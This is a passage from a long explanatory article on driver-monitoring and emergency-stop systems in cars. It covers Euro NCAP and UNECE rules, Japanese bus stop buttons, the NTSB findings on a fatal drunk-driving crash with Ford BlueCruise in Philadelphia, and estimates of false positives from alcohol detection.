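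For most of these states, "intervention" means only that the car's safety systems react earlier. The forward collision warning or automatic braking must trigger at least 0.2 seconds sooner than it would for an attentive driver. At 100 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres in that time, so the earlier response could prevent a collision or make it less severe. The lane-keeping system may also react sooner, and in some cases it must. This is close to the gentler response that Deuber and colleagues suggested after their test-track experiment.

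The driver cannot manually return the safety systems to their normal sensitivity. In this limited sense, Euro NCAP already rewards cars that overrule their drivers. The protocol allows for false detections by letting the car restore the normal setting automatically once it detects that the driver is no longer impaired.

The protocol also closes some of the gaps in the EU distraction rules. Its standard definition of repeated short glances is a total of 10 seconds looking away within any 30, so drivers can no longer avoid detection by alternating between the phone and the road. The phone tests include a phone held up in front of the windscreen. Testers distinguish between "owl" movements, in which drivers turn their heads, and "lizard" movements, in which they mostly move their eyes. Lizard movements are harder to detect from head position alone.

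Euro NCAP requires evidence from a wider range of people than the EU spot check. Systems must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all six categories of skin tone and for eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. They must also work with beards and face masks. If a hat or very dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car must alert the driver within ten seconds. But the required variations do not include strabismus or nystagmus, the eye conditions most likely to disrupt gaze tracking.

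Alcohol and drug detection is worth only two points, so a carmaker could earn 23 of the 25 without attempting it. Fitting an interlock interface does not count. A detection system has to work only at 50 km/h or more, and it can spend up to ten minutes at those speeds learning how the person drives. Someone who drives home drunk through a town might never go fast enough for it to start working.

The protocol does not specify a BAC that the system must detect or a maximum false positive rate. Carmakers must report the true positive rate (sensitivity) and submit a dossier that testers check selectively. Without the false positive rate, buyers cannot tell whether a car that earned these points often misjudges sober drivers. Because the system earns few points, carmakers have little reason to release a poor one early, and the car's mild response limits the harm if they do.

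Euro NCAP also tries to reduce annoyance without making the system too easy to dismiss. Monitoring must be on at the start of every journey, and drivers must not be able to switch it off with a single brief push of a button. If a car both warns and intervenes, its maker can suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. The car can then stay quiet but still be ready to brake earlier. This seems better than repeated beeping, which may lead drivers to turn off the monitoring.

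The protocol gives no points for warnings alone when the driver is unresponsive. A car may classify drivers as unresponsive if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or if their eyes have been closed for at least six seconds. To earn the two points, the car must then slow down by itself, either to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h.

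## Emergency stop systems for drivers who no longer respond

Some cars can already take over from a driver who has stopped responding and bring themselves to a standstill. Euro NCAP awards two points for this kind of response. The car prompts the driver, and the system treats a lack of reaction as a sign that nobody is in control. It works without measuring alcohol or recognising a disease, because the car has to stop whether the cause is a stroke, a seizure, deep sleep or enough alcohol to make the driver pass out.

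### From the first warning to the stop

According to *Emergency Stop forewarning*, a page of a Kia owner's manual, the car treats the driver as unresponsive if the warning to hold the steering wheel continues. It then displays a message on the instrument panel, sounds an alarm and, if equipped to do so, vibrates the wheel.

If the driver still does nothing, the car steers and slows itself to a stop, according to Kia's *Deceleration assist*. It flashes its hazard lights, continues the sounds and vibrations, and displays a warning that the vehicle is stopping and the driver should take control. Meanwhile, the cruise control switches to a fixed following distance, so the car presumably still reacts to traffic ahead.

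International rules limit how long a car may wait. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, applies to partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Cars approved under it must be able to stop themselves if the driver becomes unavailable. These are the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away at 100 km/h and never looks back:

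| Step | Time since looking away | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 139 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 222 m |
| Instruction to take back control at once | 13 s | 361 m |
| Emergency stop begins | 18 s | 500 m |

Carmakers can skip steps or start with a later one, so a car may act much sooner.

A car could take longer to detect that a driver has lost consciousness if the driver's eyes stay open and pointed ahead, because it would have to rely on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. It must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds without contact, or after ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It then has ten seconds to strengthen the request and another ten to begin the stop. This adds up to 25 to 30 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 700 to 830 metres. If the driver's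 hands also stay on the wheel, UNECE sets no deadline, though it requires carmakers to have some way of checking on a driver who has given no input for a long time.

These delays are tolerable only because the car is already steering itself. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If it points one degree off course at 100 km/h, it crosses the line in less than two seconds. A driver who faints with the steering assistance off may crash long before the warnings finish.

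### How gently to brake

A car that brakes steadily takes a time equal to its speed divided by its deceleration. The distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s² gives:

Time = 27.8 ÷ 2 ≈ 14 seconds

Distance = 27.8² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 193 metres

When this is added to the slowest permitted warnings for a driver who looks away, the car stops 32 seconds and almost 700 metres after the driver last looked at the road.

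Braking harder would shorten this but give the traffic behind less time to react. The last column below assumes that another car follows two seconds behind at the same speed and that its driver does not react.

| Deceleration | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Time until the following car hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 28 s | 386 m | 10.5 s |
| 2 m/s² | 14 s | 193 m | 7.5 s |
| 4 m/s² | 7 s | 96 m | 5.3 s |
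| 8 m/s² (emergency braking) | 3.5 s | 48 m | 3.7 s |

When a car brakes at 2 m/s², the driver behind has twice as long to notice the brake lights as in an emergency stop. If that driver never notices them, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 54 km/h, compared with 100 km/h in an emergency stop.

Gentle braking helps the first few drivers behind, who see the car slow down, but not those who arrive after it has stopped. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop. Hazard lights should give enough notice on a straight road in daylight, but they may not if the stopped car is just past a bend or hidden by a lorry that swerves away at the last moment.

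NHTSA has warned about this danger when a drunk driver's car is stopped in its lane, and it is still studying what a car should do in that case. The choice is easier when the driver is unconscious, because a car that isn't stopped will keep going until its driver assistance reaches its limits or it hits something.

In its 2024 rulemaking notice, the US regulator NHTSA counts an incapacitating medical emergency as a form of impairment but limits its proposals to alcohol, drowsiness and distraction.

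### Stopping in the lane or reaching the shoulder

Emergency stop systems differ in how much they steer. *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて*, an overview by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes three designs. The simplest slows the vehicle without steering it. A more capable one keeps the vehicle in its lane as it slows and stops. The most advanced changes lanes where it can and stops the vehicle at the side of the road.

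A simple stop, with no steering, is risky on any bend because a car braking at 2 m/s² travels nearly 200 metres before it stops. Keeping to the lane solves that problem but leaves a stationary car in the path of traffic. Reaching the shoulder removes most of this danger, but to get there the car must detect fast traffic behind it as well as obstacles ahead.

A car in the fast lane of a three-lane motorway has to move sideways three times to reach the shoulder. If each move took six seconds, including the time to indicate, reaching the shoulder would take 18 seconds, but a car braking at 2 m/s² from 100 km/h would stop after 14. It therefore has to maintain its speed for a while or brake more gently. Crossing lanes late is also dangerous, because once the car has slowed to 50 km/h, a vehicle doing 90 km/h in the next lane gains on it by 11 metres every second.

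UNECE requires a car's emergency function to be able to change lanes on a motorway only if the car's partial automation can already do so, by itself or with the driver's confirmation. The car should then move towards a slower or emergency lane where this is possible and safe. Other cars may stop in their lane. This seems a reasonable compromise, since changing lanes with poor rear sensors could endanger more people than stopping in the lane. But it means a driver's chance of reaching the shoulder depends partly on which convenience features the buyer paid for.

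Pulling over is harder on ordinary roads than on expressways, because there may be no shoulder and the edge of the road may be full of cyclists, pedestrians and parked cars. Japan's guidelines covered the easier cases first, starting in March 2016 with stops that involve no move to the roadside. Guidelines for shoulder stops followed for expressways in March 2018 and for ordinary roads in August 2019. According to MLIT, the 2019 guideline added a function for avoiding places where a vehicle should not stop. A level crossing is one example, because stopping there could be more dangerous than rolling on for another 50 metres.

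A car can still be in danger after it stops successfully on the shoulder. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine what happens after a self-driving car stops because it can no longer cope. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Kröger and Brettin stress that this means only the least risk available at the time, and the car may still not be safe. They cite earlier work proposing that whether such a stop is acceptable depends on how often cars make it, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

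The third condition is the hardest to meet when the driver is unconscious. A self-driving car may have a remote operator who can look through its cameras, talk to the occupants and help move it. An ordinary car usually has no such operator, and its unconscious driver cannot put out a warning triangle or even open the door. After stopping, the car should ideally unlock its doors and call for help, because the driver may need treatment within minutes and the risk of a collision grows the longer the car stays in a live lane.

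### Rules for systems already on sale

Carmakers were selling emergency stop systems before the UN had rules for them. Some got approval for systems that kept the car in its lane by classing them as "corrective steering", a category that Germany's delegate said was not really intended for this. A revision of UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, would have ended new approvals for such systems. Regulators therefore had to choose between creating a suitable category and pushing a safety feature off the market.

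A risk mitigation function is an emergency function that steers the vehicle for a limited time when the driver becomes unresponsive, to bring it to a safe stop within a "target stop area". This is a UN working definition, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) includes excerpts from discussions in which several governments expressed doubts. Britain saw benefits but was unsure how robustly the systems communicated with the driver. Sweden was still considering their effect on safety. Germany could accept stops within the lane but worried that automatic lane changes would set a precedent. Its delegate wondered whether to allow such lane changes for every kind of vehicle on every kind of road, and how they would affect pedestrians. OICA, the international carmakers' association, replied that each system's general safety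 assessment would settle those points.

The amendment to Regulation 79 passed in June 2021 with seven votes in favour, none against and 27 abstentions. Of the 46 parties applying the regulation, 34 took part in the vote. The amendment left the function optional, but three years later Regulation 171 took effect and made it compulsory for new cars with the types of partial automation covered by that regulation.

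Regulators are still working out how to test emergency stop systems. The car must warn the driver before it intervenes, but the length of that warning is hard to measure when gentle braking has no obvious starting point. France raised the problem after a case in its market surveillance, the checks authorities make on products already on sale.

The solution, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), is to treat the signal that switches on the hazard lights as the start of the intervention. Under the proposed test, that signal may come no earlier than five seconds after the warning. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the change in September 2026, and the final vote is due in March 2027. Five seconds is ample time for a driver who is awake and merely holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor, but it is not long for someone who has dozed off to wake up and understand what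 is happening.

### The stop button on Japanese buses

When a bus driver collapses, dozens of people may be in danger, but some of them can see what has happened, and Japan's rules make use of that. MLIT's *運転者異常時における大型バスの安全対策について（報告）* (2015) recounts how the transport ministry set up a working group on incapacitated drivers of large buses after a bus crash on the Hokuriku Expressway in March 2014. The group considered modifying the parking brakes of buses already in service, and vehicle manufacturers tested prototypes. Fitting every old bus with cameras and automatic steering would have been far more difficult.

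Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) published its guideline in March 2016, calling it the first in the world, and summarised it in *世界初！「ドライバー異常時対応システム」のガイドラインを策定しました* (2016). The guideline covers all motor vehicles except two-wheelers and allows the vehicle to detect the problem automatically, a driver who feels ill to press a button, or a passenger to press one. For automatic detection, the ministry's overview lists signs such as a collapsed posture, closed eyes and a lack of steering.

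Automatic sensors can make mistakes, and passengers can press the stop button as a prank. In both cases, the system must warn the driver for a set period before braking, so that a healthy driver can cancel the stop. Neither concern applies when drivers press the button themselves.

The braking must also allow for passengers standing in the aisle. A city bus travelling at 40 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop when braking at 2 m/s², and twice that distance at 1 m/s². The gentler stop is less likely to throw anyone to the floor but more likely to hit something ahead. The guideline requires sounds or displays that tell passengers why the bus is slowing, so that they can brace themselves. It also calls for an audible alarm for pedestrians and other traffic nearby.

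The first large coach with these buttons went on sale in July 2018, and a city bus followed. *ドライバー異常時対応システムを搭載した一般路線バスに係る留意事項の周知について* (Chubu District Transport Bureau, 2019) warns that the system depends on passengers' cooperation. Operators have to explain it on board, particularly to standing passengers. This is harder on a city bus than on a coach, because people get on and off all the time and few read the notices. A passenger who has never noticed the button may lose several seconds looking for it, or hesitate to stop a bus on their own judgement.

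MLIT revised its design document in October 2020 to fit the newer guidelines but left the 2016 technical requirements unchanged, according to its *ドライバー異常時対応システム（減速停止型）基本設計書* (2020).

### Why a false alarm costs so little

A driver who is awake can cancel an emergency stop by responding. According to Kia's *Forewarning*, the car's alerts return to normal once the driver reacts. UNECE specifies that putting a hand on the wheel answers the request to hold it, and looking back at the road answers the request to watch it. In some situations, a look of only a fifth of a second is enough. While partial automation is steering, the driver must be able to override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the effort needed to hold up a 5-kilogram bag. The driver can also override the system's speed control by braking harder than it does.

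The warning thus works as a second test, and a very good one. Suppose that sensors wrongly judge 100,000 fit drivers to be unresponsive, and that 99.9 percent of those drivers react in time:

Unnecessary stops = 100,000 × 0.001 = 100

The other 99,900 have lost a few seconds and may be annoyed. If a breath sensor misreads a sober driver, however, the driver can't correct the error by touching the steering wheel. This explains why carmakers can sell a system that stops a car on a motorway while sensors that would only keep a drunk driver's car parked are still in development.

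The two tests can fail together, because a faulty steering-wheel sensor that does not detect the driver's hands may not detect the driver's response either. Steering or braking firmly should still work, provided the driver realises that this is needed. Drivers who have never seen the warning may spend the first few seconds working out what it means.

Some designs would give up part of this protection by predicting whether a driver can respond. Rezaei and Azarmi used three cameras in a driving simulator to judge whether drivers were ready to take over from an automated car, based on their head, hands and posture. If a driver was not ready, the car would make a minimal-risk stop. Their best version was right 95.8 percent of the time, which means about 42 errors in every 1,000 judgements. Such a prediction could save seconds when a driver has collapsed, but it would be far too unreliable as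 the only test, and a car that has time to ask the driver should do so.

A response from the driver cancels the stop, which protects fit drivers but makes these systems nearly useless against ordinary drunk driving. A driver with a BAC of 0.15 who is weaving but awake can keep the car going by putting a hand on the wheel, because the system checks only whether the driver is conscious, not whether they are fit to drive. An emergency stop can help once a drunk driver has passed out, but by then they may have endangered themselves and others for many kilometres.

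An alarm may wake a drowsy driver, and the car then treats the emergency as over although the driver is still exhausted. UNECE requires carmakers to block the driving assistance, at least after a second emergency stop, until the driver next starts the car. This discourages people from relying on the system to drive for them. But a driver who has twice failed to respond can then keep driving without assistance, when they may need it most.

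### Little evidence from the road

Before regulators approved the risk mitigation function, Norway's delegate asked whether it carried any risks. OICA replied that zero risk did not exist, but that it knew of no crash or critical situation that such systems had caused, and of no police report suggesting one. This is mildly reassuring, but OICA represents the companies that sell the systems. Also, after a rear-end collision, the driver of the car in front may not know that it stopped by itself, and the police might not find out.

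Successful stops are even harder to count, because there is no crash to record when a car halts on the shoulder and an ambulance collects the driver. The public hears about rescues mainly through individual stories, which cannot show how often the systems fail. No regulator or carmaker seems to have published how many emergency stops the systems have made, how many of the drivers were incapacitated, or how often another vehicle hit the stopped car.

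Recalls are a poor substitute for such figures. They can reveal defects, such as a sensor that fails to detect the driver's hands, but a system that works as designed can still stop the car in a dangerous place.

Crashes caused by a driver's sudden incapacity are also rare, at 200 to 300 a year in Japan according to MLIT. If a tenth of the country's vehicles had an emergency stop system and their drivers fell ill as often as others, only 20 to 30 cases a year would involve an equipped vehicle. Even if the system prevented half of those crashes, the national total would barely change, and researchers would need several years of data to measure the effect.

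Carmakers are best placed to supply that data, because their cars could log every warning, cancellation and completed stop. UNECE already requires them to monitor partial automation in cars on the road. Its definition of a safety-critical occurrence covers collisions that happen while the system is switched on, if someone needs medical help or an airbag inflates. That should capture the worst rear-end crashes after an emergency stop. To judge whether the systems do more good than harm, regulators would also need data on the stops that ended without a collision and on what was wrong with the driver.

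## A drunk driver in a hands-free car

Emergency stop systems do nothing about a drunk driver who is awake and responds to warnings. In March 2024, one such driver was travelling through Philadelphia using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, when her car hit two stopped vehicles and killed two men. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road.

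The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It also investigated a BlueCruise crash that happened eight days earlier in San Antonio, Texas, where a distracted driver who showed no signs of intoxication hit a stationary car and killed its driver.

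### The last two minutes

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 3 March, a broken-down Toyota Prius was in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The cars were in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. A 23-year-old woman was approaching in the same lane in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Ahead of her, another car swerved around the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers.

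The table combines data from several of the Ford's recorders.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 26 s | 78 mph | The car switched to hands-free mode |
| 26 s | 71 mph | A sound and a dashboard message told the driver to look at the road |
| 23 s | 71 mph | The camera system registered her eyes on the road |
| 5 s to impact | 71–72 mph | It continuously classified her gaze as directed at the windscreen |
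| 2 s | 71 mph | The camera took a picture of her holding an object that resembled a phone |
| 0.4 s | 72 mph | The car's sensors detected the stationary Elantra, 15 metres ahead |
| Less than 0.2 s | 72 mph | The car requested a collision warning, perhaps too late to sound it |
| 0 s | 72 mph | The Ford hit the Elantra without braking or steering away |

The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. Both drivers died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph.

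She also acknowledged drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her blood serum, the liquid left after removing the cells and clotting factors. Serum holds more alcohol than whole blood, so NTSB divided the result by 1.2, then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.010 to 0.025 g/dL an hour:

BAC at the time of the test = 0.126 ÷ 1.2 = 0.105

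Lower estimate at the crash = 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.010 ≈ 0.14

Upper estimate at the crash = 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.19

This assumes that she had already absorbed all the alcohol she had drunk. Cannabis may delay absorption, and a second blood sample contained its main psychoactive substance as well as 0.078 g/dL of alcohol. Nobody documented when that sample was taken, so it is weak evidence of her state at the wheel. Even the lower estimate is well over the legal limit of 0.08 g/dL.

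Prosecutors later charged her with DUI (driving under the influence) homicide. The case had no trial date when Newsday covered the NTSB's findings in 2026.

### Why the car did not brake

The Mach-E had two systems that could have slowed it. Adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, keeps a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. Automatic emergency braking is separate and brakes when a collision is imminent.

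Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph and NTSB gives it as 65, but the Ford was travelling faster than both. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard in response on a motorway could cause a crash. Ford therefore let the system miss more stopped vehicles to avoid false alarms. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention this limitation.

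Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, that the combined radar and camera data show a real hazard. When the sensors detected the Elantra, the level was 0. Even braking at full force for the remaining 0.4 seconds would have reduced the impact speed by only about 9 mph. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at such a speed.

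The driver's speed made the crash much harder to avoid. The bend and slope of the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from about 160 metres away. If a driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the total stopping distances are:

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 63 m | 84 m | 147 m |
| 45 mph | 40 m | 34 m | 74 m |

An attentive driver could barely have stopped in time at 71 mph, and only if the swerving car had not blocked the view. The driver would have had plenty of room at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that the car's systems would also have been more likely to warn the driver or reduce the impact at the lower speed.

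Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but BlueCruise works without it. Drivers can also set this feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in this work zone. The car was going faster than that, so investigators inferred that the feature was off.

From September 2029, a US standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must engage, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car.

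### Why the camera judged her attentive

The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column, and its software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. Only looking through the windscreen counts as attentive. The car warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, but a 0.2-second glance at the road usually restarts the count.

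A drunk driver can pass this test easily, because it measures where the eyes are pointing and people can still face forward when drunk. It doesn't measure how well the driver understands what is ahead or how quickly they could brake. The Philadelphia driver responded to a warning promptly enough that the system registered her eyes on the road and cleared the alert within about three seconds. The car then travelled another 730 metres to the crash without warning her again about her gaze.

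Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate function monitors steering for signs of drowsiness and reduced alertness, but it works only when the driver is steering, so BlueCruise disabled the one system in the car that might have detected an effect of alcohol. Software that checks eye movements for signs of drunkenness would not depend on the driver steering, but it still makes too many errors to be relied on to stop a car.

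The driver may not have been looking at the road. In November 2024, NTSB investigators put a man in a stationary Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph from the crash and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver, so it can't capture an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

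The test involved one man, who was three inches taller than the driver. The test shows only that she could have used a phone without setting off a warning. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. They concluded that she was probably using it.

In San Antonio, the system failed differently. During the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for a total of one second. The software rated him attentive because each brief look at the road restarted its count of how long he had looked away. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, which exceeds Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in any 30. Adding up the time this way would probably have detected his inattention, but it would not have helped in Philadelphia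 if the system misclassified looking at a phone as looking at the road.

### Findings, recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to her distraction, probably by the phone. It linked the distraction to her misusing BlueCruise and relying on it too much. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate far above the speed limit.

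The board cannot compel anyone to act on its recommendations. It asked Ford to make three changes to driver monitoring in new cars:

- Detect repeated short glances away from the road.
- Distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it.
- Time the warnings to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for such systems.

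The monitoring in NTSB's new recommendations would not detect alcohol, so a drunk driver who put the phone away and stared ahead would still pass. NTSB therefore repeated its recommendation that NHTSA require all new vehicles to detect alcohol impairment passively and to prevent or limit driving when they detect it. It first made that recommendation after a 2021 crash in California that killed nine people.

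NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise* reported that the agency would examine whether the system keeps drivers attentive. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. This stage is more detailed and can lead to a recall. When it upgraded the case, the agency had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Ford vehicles with partial automation. In many of the other reports, owners complained that cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they or the emergency system had to brake hard.

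In *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, sent to Ford in June 2025, NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with something ahead, and asks what kinds of misuse Ford considered when developing the system and what it did to prevent them. Federal investigations were still under way when the safety board announced its findings in March 2026, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*.

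Ford told CNN that it would seriously consider the board's recommendations and that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to CBT News. Both points are fair, but they don't address the board's main criticism, which is about the design. BlueCruise allowed a drunk driver to travel at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone without any malfunction.

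### Lockouts and escalating warnings

One way regulators have tried to deal with drivers who don't supervise partial automation is to take the automation away. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars to update Autopilot, its partial automation system. The update added more alerts and a lockout that temporarily suspends automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. After crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a further inquiry in April 2024 into whether it was adequate.

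Crash reports don't reliably show whether the lockout works. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, and Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the reports between July 2021 and December 2025. NTSB attributes much of this imbalance to the fact that Tesla can learn of crashes from data its cars transmit. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB contacted it.

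A lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention, since losing the system is inconvenient. This may influence a sober driver who likes to text, but a drunk driver is less likely to think ahead. The Philadelphia driver received only one alert in the 86 seconds of hands-free driving before the crash, and she responded to it, so a lockout that required repeated failures would probably not have taken effect.

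If a lockout did catch a drunk driver, the driver could keep driving without assistance unless the car also stopped or limited its speed. The UN rule that blocks assistance after repeated emergency stops has the same drawback.

The other approach, set out in UN Regulation No. 171, is to escalate warnings and then make an emergency stop. The United States does not apply the regulation, but the Mach-E does something similar. If the driver ignores the first alert, BlueCruise adds a continuous sound and a vibration, then brakes to about 6 mph or to a standstill. In Philadelphia it never went past the first alert, because the driver looked up.

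The hands-on-wheel request in the UN regulation might have interrupted the phone use, but a drunk driver who is awake can comply with it.

Limiting speed doesn't require the car to detect the driver's condition. If BlueCruise had been limited to 45 mph in the work zone, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view instead of five, and emergency braking would have been more likely to work. A misread speed sign might annoy a sober driver but would rarely endanger anyone. But a driver in a hurry can switch BlueCruise off and speed without it.

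### Does partial automation make drunk driving safer?

Partial automation should largely prevent the weaving that Brown and colleagues measured in drivers who had been drinking, and its adaptive cruise control should keep the car from following too closely. For someone who would drive home drunk anyway, the system might prevent a crash into a tree or an oncoming car.

No study of real crashes appears to have tested this benefit among drunk drivers. According to the NTSB, IIHS researchers studied drivers in general and found that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar models with only crash avoidance systems, such as emergency braking. The study covered Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

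In Philadelphia, BlueCruise steered as intended, keeping the car in the left lane, where the two vehicles had stopped. If the drunk driver had been steering, she might still have hit them, or crashed earlier, but she might also have put the phone down to steer. The recorder data can't show which would have happened.

The opposing argument is that people will drive drunk more often, or pay less attention when they do, if they believe the car can handle the trip. Several studies the NTSB cites found that drivers do more unrelated things and look away for longer when partial automation is on. In an IIHS survey of owners, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across manufacturers. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things.

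These studies provide good evidence that partial automation encourages distraction. It plausibly encourages drunk driving too, but the studies don't show this. The safety board's cases can't show it either, because the board investigates crashes and never sees the trips on which a drunk driver got home because the car stayed in its lane.

Both effects could be real, in which case the outcome depends on their size. Suppose that partial automation reduces a drunk driver's risk of crashing by 20 percent per mile but leads people to drive 25 percent more miles drunk:

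Relative number of crashes = 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00

The two effects would cancel out. If people drove any more than that, the roads would become more dangerous even though each drunk trip was safer. Automation would also do more harm than good if it made each trip riskier, for example by encouraging drunk drivers to use their phones.

Researchers would need to know how many miles people drive with the automation on, how often those drivers are drunk and how often they crash to estimate the real figures. NHTSA has asked Ford for the total mileage with BlueCruise engaged, but mileage alone won't show how often drivers were drunk. Crash reports may not show this either, since Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash. In San Antonio, the police assessed the Ford driver at the roadside.

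## How many sober drivers would be stopped by mistake

A car that checked every driver for alcohol might prevent some drunk-driving crashes like the one in Philadelphia, but it would also stop sober people. The number stopped by mistake depends on how accurate the sensor is and how often people drive.

In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA estimated that US drivers make 227 billion trips a year and warned that even a system that is 99.9 percent accurate could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors, counting both wrongful restrictions and missed drunk drivers. The agency has not decided what accuracy it will require.

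### The national sum

Suppose that every trip begins with one check and that the sensor has a specificity of 99.9 percent, so it wrongly flags one sober driver in 1,000:

False positives = 227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million a year

That is more than twice the most that "tens of millions" can mean. Missed drunk drivers don't explain the difference, because they would add to the total. NHTSA does not show how it reached its range, but several assumptions would produce a number within it.

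The trip count comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey*, which estimates that 255 million people drove in 2022. The shares of trips by vehicle age and time of day below come from a later edition of the survey (2025). Each row changes one assumption in the basic calculation.

| Assumption | False positives a year |
|---|---|
| One check on every trip, 99.9% specificity | 227 million |
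| One check per driver per day | At most 93 million |
| Only cars up to four years old have the system (34% of trips) | 77 million |
| Specificity is 99.99% | 23 million |
| Only the newest model year has it (about 7% of trips) | 15 million |
| The car checks only on trips that start between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. (3.9%) | 9 million |

The rows on vehicle age are the most realistic, because a US standard would apply only to new cars. False positives might start at around 15 million a year and pass 100 million as older cars left the road. The 99.99 percent row matches a calculation by Bradbury (2024), a critic of the planned standard, who argued in *Comments for the Record* that one false positive in 10,000 would still disrupt millions of trips a year.

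### Most stops would be of sober drivers

To estimate how many stops would be correct, NHTSA's trip count needs a base rate. The 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving that the agency cites for 2020 come to about one trip in 1,800. If sensitivity is also 99.9 percent:

Drunk trips stopped = 127 million × 0.999 ≈ 126.9 million

Sober trips stopped = 226.9 billion × 0.001 ≈ 226.9 million

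Share of stops that are correct = 126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9) ≈ 36 percent

Nearly two in three stops would therefore be mistakes, although the sensor is right 999 times in 1,000.

The base rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. It comes from the CDC, the US public health agency, which asked adults how often in the past 30 days they had driven after "perhaps too much to drink", then multiplied the answers by 12. Nobody measured their BAC, so the survey counts a person at 0.04 who felt unsteady but misses one at 0.10 who felt fine. Some people also probably don't admit to driving drunk. The CDC's website now gives 125 million episodes for 2020, but that revision is too small to matter here.

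The European estimate cited earlier is far higher, with drivers over the legal limit covering 1.5 to 2 percent of all kilometres. Most EU countries have a lower limit than the United States, and distance is not the same as trips, but these differences may not account for a gap of about 27 times. If drivers were drunk on 1.5 percent of US trips, about 94 percent of stops would be correct, but the number of sober drivers stopped would hardly change, at 224 million. Uncertainty about the base rate therefore affects the estimate of drunk drivers caught much more than the estimate of sober drivers stopped.

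Drunk trips are also concentrated among few people. Jewett, Shults and colleagues, in *Alcohol-Impaired Driving Among Adults*, estimated that 4.2 million adults accounted for 121 million episodes in 2012, about 29 each. In the CDC's 2020 survey, only 1.5 percent of adults reported driving after drinking too much in the past 30 days. If the other 98.5 percent answered accurately, any alarm in their cars that month would have been false.

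### False stops per driver

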